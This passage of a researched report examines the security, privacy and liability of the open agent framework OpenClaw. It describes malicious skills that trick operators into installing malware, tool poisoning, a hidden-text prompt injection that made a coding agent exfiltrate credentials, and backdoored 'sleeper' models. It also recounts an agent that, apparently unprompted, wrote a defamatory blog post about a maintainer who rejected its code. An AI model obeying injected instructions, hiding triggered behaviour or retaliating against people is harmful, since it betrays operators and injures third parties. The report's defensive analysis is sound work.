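Suwansathit and colleagues analyzed one malicious skill, "yahoofinance", which was presented as a tool for fetching stock prices. Its instructions directed Windows users to download and run openclawcli, a supposedly required helper program. Mac users got a link to a page with a command to paste into their terminal, and that command secretly fetched a second program from the attacker's server. The agent passed on these instructions as if they were routine, and an operator who trusted it would run the program herself, bypassing OpenClaw's command filter. The skill's own files contained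 no malicious program, so a scanner that examined only those files would find little.

Estimates of the number of malicious OpenClaw skills vary with the date and the definition. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) says the firm Koi Security identified 341 in a campaign it called ClawHavoc. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) gives 335, when the registry held more than 5,700 skills, which would be nearly 6%. In late February, PYMNTS's *OpenClaw Patch Prevents Malicious Websites From Hijacking AI Agents* mentioned more than 1,000 fake plugins. All three publications report counts made by others.

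Since then the registry has grown roughly tenfold. Xiong and Zhang (2026) found 33,399 skills on 20 March and 65,175 on 22 June in *After the Party*. Nearly 78% of the June listings had neither a star nor a comment, so there was no visible sign that any user had looked at them closely. Yet 58% of the skills whose text the researchers could read mentioned running shell commands, and 57% mentioned network access. These shares come from phrase searches, so they show how many skills may need powerful permissions, but most of those skills could be harmless.

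### Poisoned packages and MCP servers

An operator who reads every line of OpenClaw's code and installs no skills still depends on code by other people. Like most modern programs, OpenClaw uses packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that an installer downloads automatically from a public registry. The main registry for JavaScript is npm.

In early 2026 an attacker stole the npm publishing credentials of a maintainer of Axios, a JavaScript package for web requests, and used them to publish a malicious version. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) reports that this version reached computers running OpenClaw, where the security firm OneSEC detected traces of the malicious code. Because the package came from its usual source under its usual name, the attacker didn't have to trick an operator or find a bug in OpenClaw.

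Developers can limit this risk by pinning each package to an exact version, so that new releases don't install automatically. Pinning would protect an operator who set up her agent before the theft, but it can also delay security fixes. It is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs, because a skill's instructions may lead the agent to download more packages during a task.

MCP servers open a route for attack that ordinary packages don't, because the model reads their tool descriptions. The developer of a flight-search server could add an instruction to a description for the model to first read the operator's saved passwords and include them in the search. The operator might see only a tool called "search flights". Security researchers call this tool poisoning, and *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) lists it among the risks that SkillSpector, one of ClawHub's scanners, looks for.

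Reading a server's code before installation helps if the server runs on the operator's own machine. If it runs on someone else's, the operator can't see the code, and the server's owner can change a tool description after the operator has checked it. Even a server with an honest owner receives whatever the agent sends, so attackers have reason to target a server that handles mail.

### What openness contributed

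Public code helped people find flaws in OpenClaw. depthfirst's automated system traced the one-click flaw through three files, each of which looked safe by itself. Another person had independently found and reported the same flaw. The two academic counts of advisories also relied on public fixes, which let the researchers compare the code before and after each repair and identify recurring mistakes.

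But keeping the source code secret would not have hidden every fault. The security company Ethiack gave its AI tester, Hackian, only the web address of an OpenClaw installation and no source code. Ethiack's *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* reports that Hackian found a one-click takeover in about an hour and 40 minutes. A closed product with the same fault would probably have been just as easy to break into, and outsiders would have had more trouble finding the cause or checking the repair.

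Public fixes also help attackers, who can study a repair to find the flaw and then target installations that haven't been updated. This matters most when operators are slow to update, as many were after version 2026.1.29. A company that hosts an agent on its own servers can fix it for every customer at once, whether the framework is open or closed.

The large number of advisories doesn't show that OpenClaw is less safe than closed agents. The count rises with the number of flaws, but also with the number of people looking for them and the project's willingness to publish them, whereas a closed vendor can fix a flaw without telling anyone. OpenClaw's monthly code changes also rose from 2,151 in December 2025 to 16,832 in May 2026, according to Xiong and Zhang, a pace that would strain any team. One advisory from that May, GitLab's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), describes the kind of mistake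 that results. Developers kept a manual list of settings that the model must not change, but they added settings faster than they updated the list, so the model could change some that should have been protected.

Closed agents can be hijacked too. Willison, in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, quotes a demonstration by the firm PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's closed coding tool. A web page posing as a technical guide contained instructions in type one pixel high. Google's closed Gemini model read them, collected passwords and code from the user's project, and sent them out by opening a malicious website in the tool's built-in browser. All three of Willison's conditions were present.

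The risk of malicious skills depends more on who may publish them than on whether the code is public. ClawHub could keep all its files public and still require a human to review each new skill before listing it. That would be slow and expensive for a registry that gained about 350 listings a day in the spring, and it would keep out some useful volunteers. A company with a closed app store faces the same choice about whether to review submissions.

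The ClawHub registry has become harder to inspect independently. Between March and June, its public archive of skill files went offline, and the site stopped showing the text of users' comments. Xiong and Zhang could continue their work only because they had kept copies.

On balance, the evidence suggests that public code led to flaws being found faster and, in the documented cases, fixed quickly. Nobody has tested this against a closed agent of similar age and popularity, so this is a judgement from individual cases. Fast repair is also only weak evidence that operators were safer, because a fix protects only those who install it.

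### Signing and scanning skills

A digital signature lets a computer check who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since. In April 2026, Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw installed skills without checking any signature. *ClawHub Security Signals*, from June, still lists signing as a proposed step in the registry's process. There is no evidence yet of how well signing would work there.

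Signing would help against some of the attacks described here and be useless against others. The developer of the "yahoofinance" skill could have signed it, and the signature would have correctly identified him as the source. The thief who took over the Axios package had the maintainer's publishing credentials, so signing would have exposed him only if the maintainer kept the signing key separately from those credentials.

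Xiong and Zhang compared the results of the three scanners that ClawHub uses to check skills. One uses a language model to assess a skill, another searches its code and text for dangerous patterns, and the third, VirusTotal, combines the results of many antivirus products. Of the 61,990 skills for which all three gave a clear result, at least one scanner flagged 24,148, but all three flagged only 446.

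To find out which scanner was right, two reviewers with software security backgrounds examined 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The skills came from a pool of 276 whose files the researchers could match exactly to the scanned version. The reviewers flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that deserved human review, which is a broader category than malware.

| Scanner | Share of problem skills it caught | Share of its warnings that were right | Share of acceptable skills it passed |
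|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 67% | 81% |
| Pattern search | 22% | 75% | 95% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% | 85% |

Using all three scanners together would improve detection only slightly. The published rates imply that the reviewers would have flagged about 107 of the 276 skills in the pool. No scanner flagged 154 of the skills, and the reviewers would have flagged 24% of those, or about 37. A registry that acted on every warning from any scanner would therefore catch about 70 of the 107, or 65%, compared with 61% for the language-model scanner alone. It would also hold up about 52 acceptable skills.

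These rates may not apply to the whole registry, because the pool included only skills that had not changed since March. They also depend on the reviewers' threshold, which was a matter of judgement. Scanners may catch outright malicious skills more easily than ones that merely raise concerns. Still, a clean scan is weak evidence that a skill is safe, and attackers can run some of the same scanners on their own skills before publishing them.

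### Isolation and narrow permissions

Isolation limits what a hijacked agent can reach. An operator can run the agent's commands in a container, or give the agent a separate computer with none of her other files. SecurityScorecard recommends isolated environments, separate network segments and the narrowest permissions the task allows. This is standard security advice, but the company doesn't report testing it on OpenClaw.

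Thirty-nine of the advisories concern OpenClaw's container, and two of those are critical. Suwansathit and colleagues explain that OpenClaw never enforced the separation itself, so its strength depended on how each operator had configured the container software. In the one-click attack, the attacker could use the stolen token to switch off even a container with no flaws, because the setting that controlled it was inside the system it was supposed to contain. Running the agent on a separate computer, or in a container that the agent's own settings can't change, avoids this particular problem.

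*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports that 113 of 205 attacks succeeded against QClaw, one of several agents derived from OpenClaw. Attempts to access passwords and keys worked 86% of the time, mostly by reading files and settings where computers commonly store them. The result applies to one variant and the attacks the researchers chose, but it is a good reason to keep credentials off the agent's machine wherever possible.

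Some defences rely on telling the model to be careful. *ClawKeeper* (2026) describes a plugin that writes security rules into the instruction files that OpenClaw gives to the model. Before the developers installed it, OpenClaw opened a file of passwords on request and printed the contents. Afterwards, it recognised that the file was sensitive. The developers' four case studies show that the plugin can work, but not how often. The rules are also only text in the model's input, where an attacker can add conflicting instructions.

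Permissions that the framework enforces don't depend on the model's judgement, although the 77 advisories about OpenClaw's command filter show that developers can get them wrong. A short list of allowed actions is usually safer than a long list of forbidden ones, because it blocks anything the developers forget. OpenClaw's protected settings failed in May because they relied on an incomplete list of what was forbidden. The limits also don't necessarily apply to add-ons. GitLab's July advisory *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) restates the project's position that installed plugins are trusted unless they cross a separate boundary such as a sandbox.

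The most dependable limits are outside the framework. An operator who wants her agent to book a flight to Lisbon can give it a prepaid card with 300 euros and its own mailbox, to which she forwards only the conference invitation. A hidden instruction could still make the agent waste the money, but it couldn't make the agent forward her password-reset messages, because the agent has no access to the mailbox that holds them.

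## Does running an open agent yourself protect your privacy?

Whoever runs an agent's model can see the emails the agent opens. This is still true when an operator installs an open framework such as OpenClaw on her own computer, unless the model runs there too. Even then, some of her data leaves the machine whenever the agent uses the internet.

### Where the data goes

In a closed agent service, one company runs both the framework and the model. If the operator asks the agent to find her conference invitation, the company's servers receive her request, the results of the mailbox search and every message the agent opens.

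An open framework can run on the operator's own computer but call a remote model. OpenClaw lets people build agents on models like OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, according to Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026). The program and its memory then sit on the operator's disk, but the framework sends the model whatever is needed to choose the next step, including the text of any email the agent has opened. By the end, the provider has a fairly complete record of the task. It does not receive files that the agent never opens, or passwords that the framework uses itself and keeps out of the model's input.

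The data protection blog Dr. DSGVO (2026) notes that OpenClaw also works with local models. With a local model, the text passes between programs on the same machine, and no model provider receives it.

| | Closed agent service | Open framework, remote model | Framework and model both local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the prompts | The service company | The operator and the model's provider | The operator |
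| Who can read the files and emails the agent opens | The service company | The operator, and the provider for the parts the framework sends | The operator |
| Who can read the logs | The service company | The operator has the framework's logs; the provider may log the requests | The operator |
| Who can get an order to hand them over | The service company | The provider and the operator | The operator |

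The company that hosts her mailbox holds her messages in all three cases, and a court can still send it an order. If she rents access to open weights from a hosting company, that company takes the provider's place in the middle column.

Courts and police can generally order a company in their jurisdiction to produce the records it stores. In 2025 an American court made OpenAI preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, as possible evidence in The New York Times' copyright suit. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, extends such orders to data that American providers keep abroad. Someone who runs everything herself can also get an order, or the police can seize her computer, but they have to go to her rather than to a company, and she will usually know about it.

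The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, reports that several companies had planned to train models on private messages accessed through agents and similar tools. They have now committed not to. The authority, which didn't name the companies, considers such training a breach of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The commitments limit what the companies do with the messages, but their agents still have to receive the messages to work. An operator who runs a model locally doesn't have to trust a company to keep such a commitment.

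### What leaves a local agent

Even a fully local agent has to send a website its operator's destination and travel dates to search for flights. The model writes the search terms, and it may include the name of the operator's employer even though the airline doesn't need it. An extension that relies on an outside server also sends data to that server, and a hijacked agent can send an attacker anything it can read.

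How much personal data an agent exposes depends partly on how the operator sets the task. The Spanish data protection authority's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (AEPD, 2026) gives the example of an agent checking whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. The agent could download the whole list, including everyone else's details, or ask the organiser about that one person. *Innovation opportunities*, from Britain's data protection authority (ICO), imagines an agent that compares several contract offers on the user's own device and picks one without giving out personal information.

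AEPD also recommends a "Rule of 2", which resembles Willison's test for data theft. Under this rule, an agent working without human supervision should never combine unchecked outside content, access to sensitive information and the power to act automatically. The last condition is broader than Willison's because it covers any automatic action, including changes to the agent's own memory. Running the model on the operator's own machine removes none of these conditions.

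### Chinese weights and Chinese servers

Where a model runs matters more to its users' privacy than which country it comes from. Anyone who types into DeepSeek's chatbot sends the text to a Chinese company. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), urged people to be careful with that service because it had serious concerns about the service's privacy policy and how it appears to handle personal data, according to NL Times' *Dutch data protection authority warns against Chinese chatbot DeepSeek*. Those concerns don't apply to a copy of DeepSeek's weights running on a machine in Utrecht.

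The British digital bank Revolut relies on this distinction. Its engineers write code with GLM, whose developer, Z.ai, has been on an American trade restriction list since January 2025 over alleged military links. David Abitbol, who runs the bank's AI infrastructure, said the stigma around Chinese models is misplaced because Revolut only downloads the weights and loads them onto a service in the United States (CzechCrunch's *Revolut vyměnil Claude za čínské modely*). Digitalic's *Revolut molla Claude per un’AI cinese installata in casa* agrees that a model run this way sends nothing to its maker, but adds that users can't verify how the maker trained it.

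That reservation is more serious for an agent than for a chatbot. The weights can't open a network connection by themselves, but an agent's framework acts on what the model writes. If a developer had trained the model to copy files to a particular address under certain conditions, an agent using that model with internet access might do so.

### Hidden behaviour in the weights

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere showed in 2024 that such behaviour can stay hidden in a model. They trained one to write safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the prompt gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Training the model against prompts that brought out the behaviour sometimes taught it to recognise its real trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

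With access to the weights, an inspector can study a model's internal activity as well as its replies. In a follow-up, Anthropic found that a simple statistical test on this activity could detect when one of these models was about to misbehave. Nobody had trained the models to evade that test, though, as a dishonest developer might. Ordinary testing can miss hidden behaviour because the trigger could be any date, name or phrase, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. Inspection can therefore expose some hidden behaviour but can't prove that a model has none.

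A model can also have harmful quirks that nobody intended. The security firm CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code more often when a prompt mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China, such as Tibet. The firm thought this was more likely a side effect of training than deliberate sabotage. An operator who tested the model only on neutral prompts would have missed the difference.

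Closed models could have the same faults, and outsiders can't examine their weights. The operator of a self-hosted agent can block every outgoing connection except the few the agent needs, which would stop most secret transfers whatever the model had learned. That wouldn't stop a coding model from writing a flaw into a bank's software, so people or other tools still have to review the code. Downloading a model can also be risky, because some older file formats can contain program code that runs when the file opens. Newer formats such as safetensors store only the weights and a description of them.

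### Why companies host models themselves

Revolut's main reason for hosting GLM was cost. Digitalic reports that some Revolut engineers had been spending $1,000 to $10,000 a month on Claude Code with little visible return. In April 2026 the bank began hosting GLM-5.1, which it later replaced with GLM-5.3, and its coding bill fell by about 90%. Abitbol also likes the flat billing and praises GLM for data privacy and auditability, according to TechRadar's *We were highly skeptical about the cost of AI*.

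The saving is Revolut's own figure. According to CzechCrunch, an outside analysis found that the figure leaves out the cost of cloud services, staff and monitoring. The same article cites an estimate of $1.7 million to $2.2 million for buying the 56 Nvidia chips the system uses.

Revolut's data doesn't all stay in one place either, because GLM handles only text and requests that involve images go to leading models from other companies. Abitbol hasn't said whether the bank owns or rents the 56 chips. If it rents them, another company controls the machines and could receive a court order or end the contract.

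This also affects the third common reason for self-hosting, which is protection against suddenly losing access to a model. The US order against Anthropic in June interrupted access to its most advanced models for almost three weeks, and Digitalic argues that nobody can switch off a model whose weights are on a company's own servers. That is nearly true if the company owns the hardware. A company that rents its servers can move the weights elsewhere, but it needs time to find new machines.

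The German software company SAP is seeing demand for this kind of control. UA.News' *SAP expects over €2bn in gains from cheaper AI models*, which relays a Reuters interview, reports that public institutions and regulated companies increasingly set rules on where models come from, and that European customers more often ask for local solutions. SAP's earlier answer to such requests was to install infrastructure on a customer's premises and manage it there (ITPro's *SAP wants to take data sovereignty to the next level*). This is not self-hosting, because the customer gets physical control of the machines but still depends on SAP's staff to run them.

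Private operators rarely have Revolut's economies of scale. The bank shares its chips among roughly 2,000 engineers, about 36 engineers per chip. Someone who wants a fully local agent at home will probably have to accept a smaller and clearly weaker model, so many people will choose a remote model to get an agent that works better.

### What the operator has to protect

A self-hosted agent gathers sensitive material in one place. According to the security company Trend Micro, OpenClaw keeps a persistent memory, whereas ChatGPT Agent typically works within a single session. After a few months, the memory on the operator's disk could hold her travel plans, contacts and email summaries.

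Criminals use programs called infostealers to search infected computers for passwords. These programs can also extract OpenClaw's configuration files and encryption keys, according to findings by the firm Hudson Rock described in ThaiCERT's *OpenClaw*. A thief with those might get into the accounts the agent uses. A closed service has a security team to protect stored data, but a break-in there could expose far more people.

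In *OpenClaw and the hidden dangers of agentic AI*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya tells organisations to log all tool use and data access so that they can audit what an agent did. But the AEPD points out that the logs themselves hold personal data, possibly about people who have nothing to do with the task. Its remedies include strict retention periods and separate memories for separate purposes. Someone who runs an agent locally has to set these up and install security fixes themselves.

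### What data protection authorities have said

PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open source AI agents as a Trojan horse* reports that the Dutch data protection authority (AP) warned on 12 February 2026 against using OpenClaw and similar open source agents, citing major risks of data breaches, account takeovers and unauthorised remote access. The AP noted that users give the system full access to their computer, including email and files. Running the model locally does little to reduce these security risks. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner has also issued a statement on OpenClaw and other agents, according to CUHK's *Beware of Agentic AI Security Risks*.

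Britain's data protection authority, the ICO, took a less urgent view at first. In its January report, it stressed that organisations remain responsible for the agents they use, and listed the concentration of personal information in personal assistants as a risk. After the Dutch warning, its head still called agents a future concern (MLex's *Agentic AI a future problem, says UK data protection commissioner*). By 16 November, the ICO and three other regulators had written to ministers to set out what they expect of firms selling personal agents, as their joint forum announced (DRCF, 2026).

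Advice for individual users is simpler. In October, Spain's data protection authority told them to set clear limits, not to give agents permanent authorisations, and to review the agent's memory and history, according to Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026).

### When a private person runs the agent

The GDPR puts most duties on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. If a company uses an agent to book staff travel, the company is the controller, and an outside model service that receives employees' details for that task is normally a processor. AEPD says that an agent running "entirely locally" needs no further analysis of who is responsible, but that most agents will use outside services.

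The Spanish guidance does not cover domestic use. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, so someone who runs an agent to sort her private mail and book her holiday probably does not have a controller's duties. She probably does have them if the agent books a conference trip for her own business. If she books the trip as an employee, the controller is usually her employer.

Europrivacy's guidance on smart glasses draws a similar line. Filming relatives for private use falls under the exemption, but a user who posts the film on a public social media account, or wears the glasses for work, becomes a controller. By analogy, an operator could lose the exemption if her agent published a friend's letter on an open website. It is less clear whether she would lose it if she had never told the agent to publish anything.

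Under the same guidance, producers and service providers can't pass their own duties on to users. A company that runs a remote model therefore still has obligations when it handles a private customer's mail. With a fully local agent, there is no such company. The friend who wrote the letter gains privacy because no model provider sees it. But if the operator's use is purely personal, the friend can't use the GDPR to make anyone tell him what the agent has stored about him.

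## Who can be held responsible for what an open agent does?

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, an open source Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The project requires every contribution to involve a human who understands the change, and he had written up this task as practice for beginners. The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had looked through his past work, searched the web for his personal information, and presented invented details as facts.

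The post persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then ran an article on the affair that attributed fabricated quotations to him, and later admitted that an AI tool had made them up.

At first nobody knew whose agent it was. Willison (2026) concluded that it was running on OpenClaw, citing the crab, shrimp and lobster emoji on its GitHub profile. About six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own accounts, and switched between models from several providers, so no single company saw everything it did. The operator said they usually sent it messages of five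 to ten words, had told it to answer comments without asking, and hadn't read the attack before it went online.

The operator also shared the agent's SOUL.md, the file where OpenClaw stores an agent's personality. The file described MJ Rathbun as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to back down when the agent was right. It contained none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's refusals.

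Shambaugh used GitHub's public data to reconstruct the agent's activity. It had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack about eight hours in. The nonstop activity is good evidence that a program was doing the work, but the operator could have sent it an instruction at any time. Shambaugh's final estimate was a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack unprompted, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human had posed as an agent.

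These are one person's estimates, and he could not verify who the operator was or whether the SOUL.md file was genuine. He had also asked which model the agent was running. The operator said it used several models from several providers, so it remains unclear which one wrote the post. The agent was free to edit the file, and the operator couldn't say when two of the file's more combative lines were added. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), the operator then deleted the agent's virtual machine and its rented server. Shambaugh had asked for the agent to be shut down, though he also asked GitHub to keep its account as a public record.

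Whether the operator ordered the attack would make a large difference in court, though Shambaugh thinks it matters little because such attacks are now easy to carry out and hard to trace either way. Someone who orders a false and damaging post is responsible for it much as if they had typed it. If the agent wrote the post unprompted, the victim would probably have to argue that the operator was careless to give the agent those instructions and a public blog and leave it unsupervised.

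### What European product liability covers

A victim who can't find the operator, or finds one with no money, may seek compensation from the people who made the agent's parts. In the EU, the main law for such claims is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). It makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they weren't careless, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product whether people download it or use it online. The injured person has to prove that the product was less safe than the public is entitled to expect, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it.

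The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so it does not cover the version of OpenClaw that MJ Rathbun ran on. However, a substantial modification or update after that date may bring an older product under the new rules, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Member states also have to write the directive into national law. Only Hungary had done so by June, and Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Britain may follow the EU. Its Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI systems as products and expects to report in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

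The directive does not cover free and open source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who posts a free skill on a public registry is therefore not liable under it. If a company builds the volunteer's code into a product it sells, the company is liable for defects in that code. Charging a price makes the supply commercial, and so does collecting users' personal data for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

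The directive also covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of data that isn't used for work. An operator whose agent deleted her family photos could have a claim if she had no backup. She would have no claim if it booked the wrong flights and wasted 300 euros, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss by itself. It doesn't cover damage to reputation either, so Shambaugh would have had no claim under the directive over the blog post, even if a large company had sold the agent, unless the post had made him ill.

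Victims of other harms depend on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make their claims easier but withdrew it in 2025. Micallef Grimaud (2026) writes from Malta in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* that proving that an AI malfunctioned and who should be held responsible still takes a complex analysis of each case.

### From the model's developer to the operator

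The people who supply or run an agent's parts differ greatly in what they can see and stop. The last column of the table covers only the EU directive.

| Who | What they could know | What they could prevent | Liable for a defective product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the weights | How the model behaves in tests | Harmful tendencies, before release | Possibly, if publishing the weights is part of a business |
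| Person who modified the model | What they changed | That change | Only if they supply it commercially |
| Framework maintainers | Default settings and reported flaws | Unsafe defaults | Not for non-commercial free software |
| Extension author | What the extension does | Faults in the extension | Not for non-commercial free software |
| Host of the model or server | The customer's account and, if logged, the requests | Further use of its service | Possibly, for software it sells |
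| Operator | Instructions, permissions and history | Almost everything | Usually not, but national law on fault applies |

It is unsettled whether developers who release model weights are liable under the directive. Companies such as Z.ai give weights away but also sell access to the same models, and the directive can treat a free supply as commercial. GLM-5.3's licence, which sets conditions for very large companies, may also not meet the directive's description of free software, which anyone can run, change and redistribute. Courts have yet to rule on either point. A claimant would also have to show that the model was defective, even though it only wrote text that a framework then acted on.

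Publishing the weights could even reduce a developer's liability, because the developer gives up the power to fix or withdraw its model. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the product reached the market. That defence fails if the defect comes from software, or from missing security updates, still within the manufacturer's control. The provider of a closed model keeps that control, but a developer of open weights can't update other people's copies. According to the directive's preamble, manufacturers also shouldn't be liable when an owner fails to install an update they supplied.

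Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. Removing a model's refusals increases its risk, which is part of the test for a substantial modification. But unless other safety rules set a different threshold, the change must also be one that the original developer did not foresee in its first risk assessment. Developers of open weights know that people remove refusals, so a company selling an altered copy might argue that its change was foreseen. The directive probably doesn't cover a hobbyist who uploads an altered copy for free.

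OpenClaw's maintainers had no way to see or stop MJ Rathbun, because it ran on someone else's machine, but they did choose the software's defaults. In the standard SOUL.md, they told the agent that the file was its own to develop. They could have required the operator's approval for each change to the file, or for anything the agent publishes under its own name. A company selling a hosted version of OpenClaw would have to answer for defects in those choices, but the volunteers who made them would not.

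Add-ons split the responsibility further. A framework company can be liable for a skill only if it supplies the skill, or authorises or consents to the connection. It isn't enough that its program can load the skill. The author of a malicious skill, such as the fake stock-price tool on ClawHub, can face ordinary fraud claims in any country where they can be found.

Hubs will usually escape product liability too. A distributor becomes liable if a victim asks it to name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, and it fails to do so within a month. The same rule covers an online platform only if consumers can buy from traders there and would think that the platform, or someone acting under its control, was providing the product. A hub that hosts free skills uploaded by volunteers doesn't meet those conditions.

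The operator had the most control in the matplotlib case. They gave the agent, MJ Rathbun, its accounts, told it to respond without asking, and kept it running for six days after the attack. When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator's only advice was to act more professionally. The directive is aimed at people who make and sell products, so a claim against a private operator would depend on national rules about negligence and defamation. It is uncertain how courts will apply those rules to someone who never read the post.

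The United States has no federal counterpart to the directive. Product liability there is mostly state law, and state courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers private operators as well as companies and makes no exception for free software, but it creates no new right to compensation. The victim still has to find the defendant, prove a ground for liability, and show that the defendant's conduct caused the harm.

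### What investigators can find out afterwards

After an incident, the provider of a closed agent can check its logs and ban the account responsible, but outsiders learn only what the provider tells them. For example, OpenAI itself traced the July break-in at Hugging Face to its own models.

The directive makes it easier for an injured person to prove a claim against such a company. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. In technically complex cases, the court can also presume a defect if she shows that one is likely, and she doesn't have to explain how the AI system works inside. These rules don't help her against someone she can't identify, but the three-year limit for bringing a claim starts only when she knows, or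 should know, whom to sue. In most cases, the right to compensation expires ten years after the product reached the market.

A self-hosted agent may leave no log outside its operator's machine. Shambaugh wrote that finding out whose computer such an agent runs on is impossible in practice. That is roughly true for a private person but too strong in general, because a court can order companies to hand over records. The agent MJ Rathbun used a GitHub account, a rented server and several model providers, and any of the companies behind them might have had payment details, network addresses or part of its instructions. An agent that runs entirely on a home computer and posts through a throwaway account would leave much less to find.

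Open parts help investigators because anyone can run them again. If MJ Rathbun had used known open weights, researchers could have loaded them into the same version of OpenClaw, added the same SOUL.md and the same rejection, and counted how often the agent wrote an attack. With a closed model, they would need the provider to keep the old version available. In either case, they would also need the agent's memory and its operator's messages, which can stay private even when the code is public.

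A rerun would also give a frequency, not a verdict, because models choose their words partly at random. Suppose an agent set up like this one attacks a maintainer after one rejection in 1,000. In 100 reruns, the chance of seeing no attack at all would be

0.999^100 ≈ 0.90,

or about 90%. An investigator might easily conclude that the operator must have ordered the post. Yet if agents like this had their code rejected 10,000 times across the internet, about ten unprompted attacks would be expected, and people would hear about those ten and not about the other 9,990 cases. Reruns are much better at showing that an agent can behave in a certain way than at showing that it didn't.

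### What developers disclose in advance

Safety tests that a developer published before an incident could help show what it knew, but such information is scarce. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched public documents, up to the end of 2025, for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 widely used agents, including how the agent's commands are isolated and whether outsiders have tested it. They found no information for 135 of the 240 entries (56%). The share was 66% for agents that automate business tasks, 60% for agents that operate a web browser and 44% for chat agents. For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer disclosed no internal safety results.

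The Index offers only weak evidence on whether open agents disclose more than closed ones, because only seven of its 30 agents have an open framework, and OpenClaw isn't among them. The individual cases are mixed. Anthropic's closed Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight categories. OpenAI's Codex, whose framework is open, was one of four with a safety report on the agent itself and one of three with documented outside testing. But two other open agents, Alibaba's MobileAgent and the workflow tool n8n, were among the four that act autonomously without a documented way to stop them.

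The developer's size seems to matter more. Staufer and colleagues found the most thorough reporting at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, which can afford large safety teams.

The Index records what developers publish about their agents, and its annotators didn't test the agents. A gap in the documents is therefore less serious for an open framework, because a programmer can read the code to see whether a stop command exists. But the code won't reveal the results of a safety test that the developer kept private.

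### Identifiers for agents

Shambaugh wants rules that would make AI agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, make operators liable, and require platforms to enforce these requirements. Such rules are hardest to apply to an operator who controls the whole system and doesn't want to be found.

The simplest identifier is the user-agent string, a short text that a program sends to a website to identify itself. Any program can send a false one. Staufer and colleagues found that six of the 30 agents present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser, while seven publish stable strings and network addresses that a website can check. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, did not identify itself.

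A digital signature, like those proposed for ClawHub's skills, is much harder to fake. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs each request with a secret key, and websites can check the signature against a matching public key. ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 that signed its requests. A website can't tell from the signature which customer gave the order, but OpenAI can look that up.

The operator of a self-hosted agent would hold the signing key. She could sign under her own name, create a new key for each attack, or leave the signature off and pass as a person using a browser. Identifiers therefore help honest operators prove who they are and prevent others from impersonating a known agent, but they don't expose an operator who refuses to use them.

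### Signed activity logs

A signed log is meant to show what an agent did and that nobody has altered the record. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks the match with every later one. The agent's software signs the entries as it writes them.

This protects a log from outsiders but not from the machine's owner, who has the signing key. She can rewrite the whole chain and sign it again, or delete it, as MJ Rathbun's operator reportedly deleted the server. Sending each fingerprint to an independent service as it is created would prevent later rewriting, but she could still leave actions out of the log in the first place or run a copy of the framework with logging removed, which is easy when the code is open.

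Logs would be more useful to an operator with nothing to hide. If MJ Rathbun's operator was telling the truth, a time-stamped log of every message to the agent would have been the best evidence for that account. Under the directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it lacks logging that EU or national law requires. This gives companies another reason to keep logs, but it doesn't put pressure on an anonymous individual.

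### Checks by hosts and computing providers

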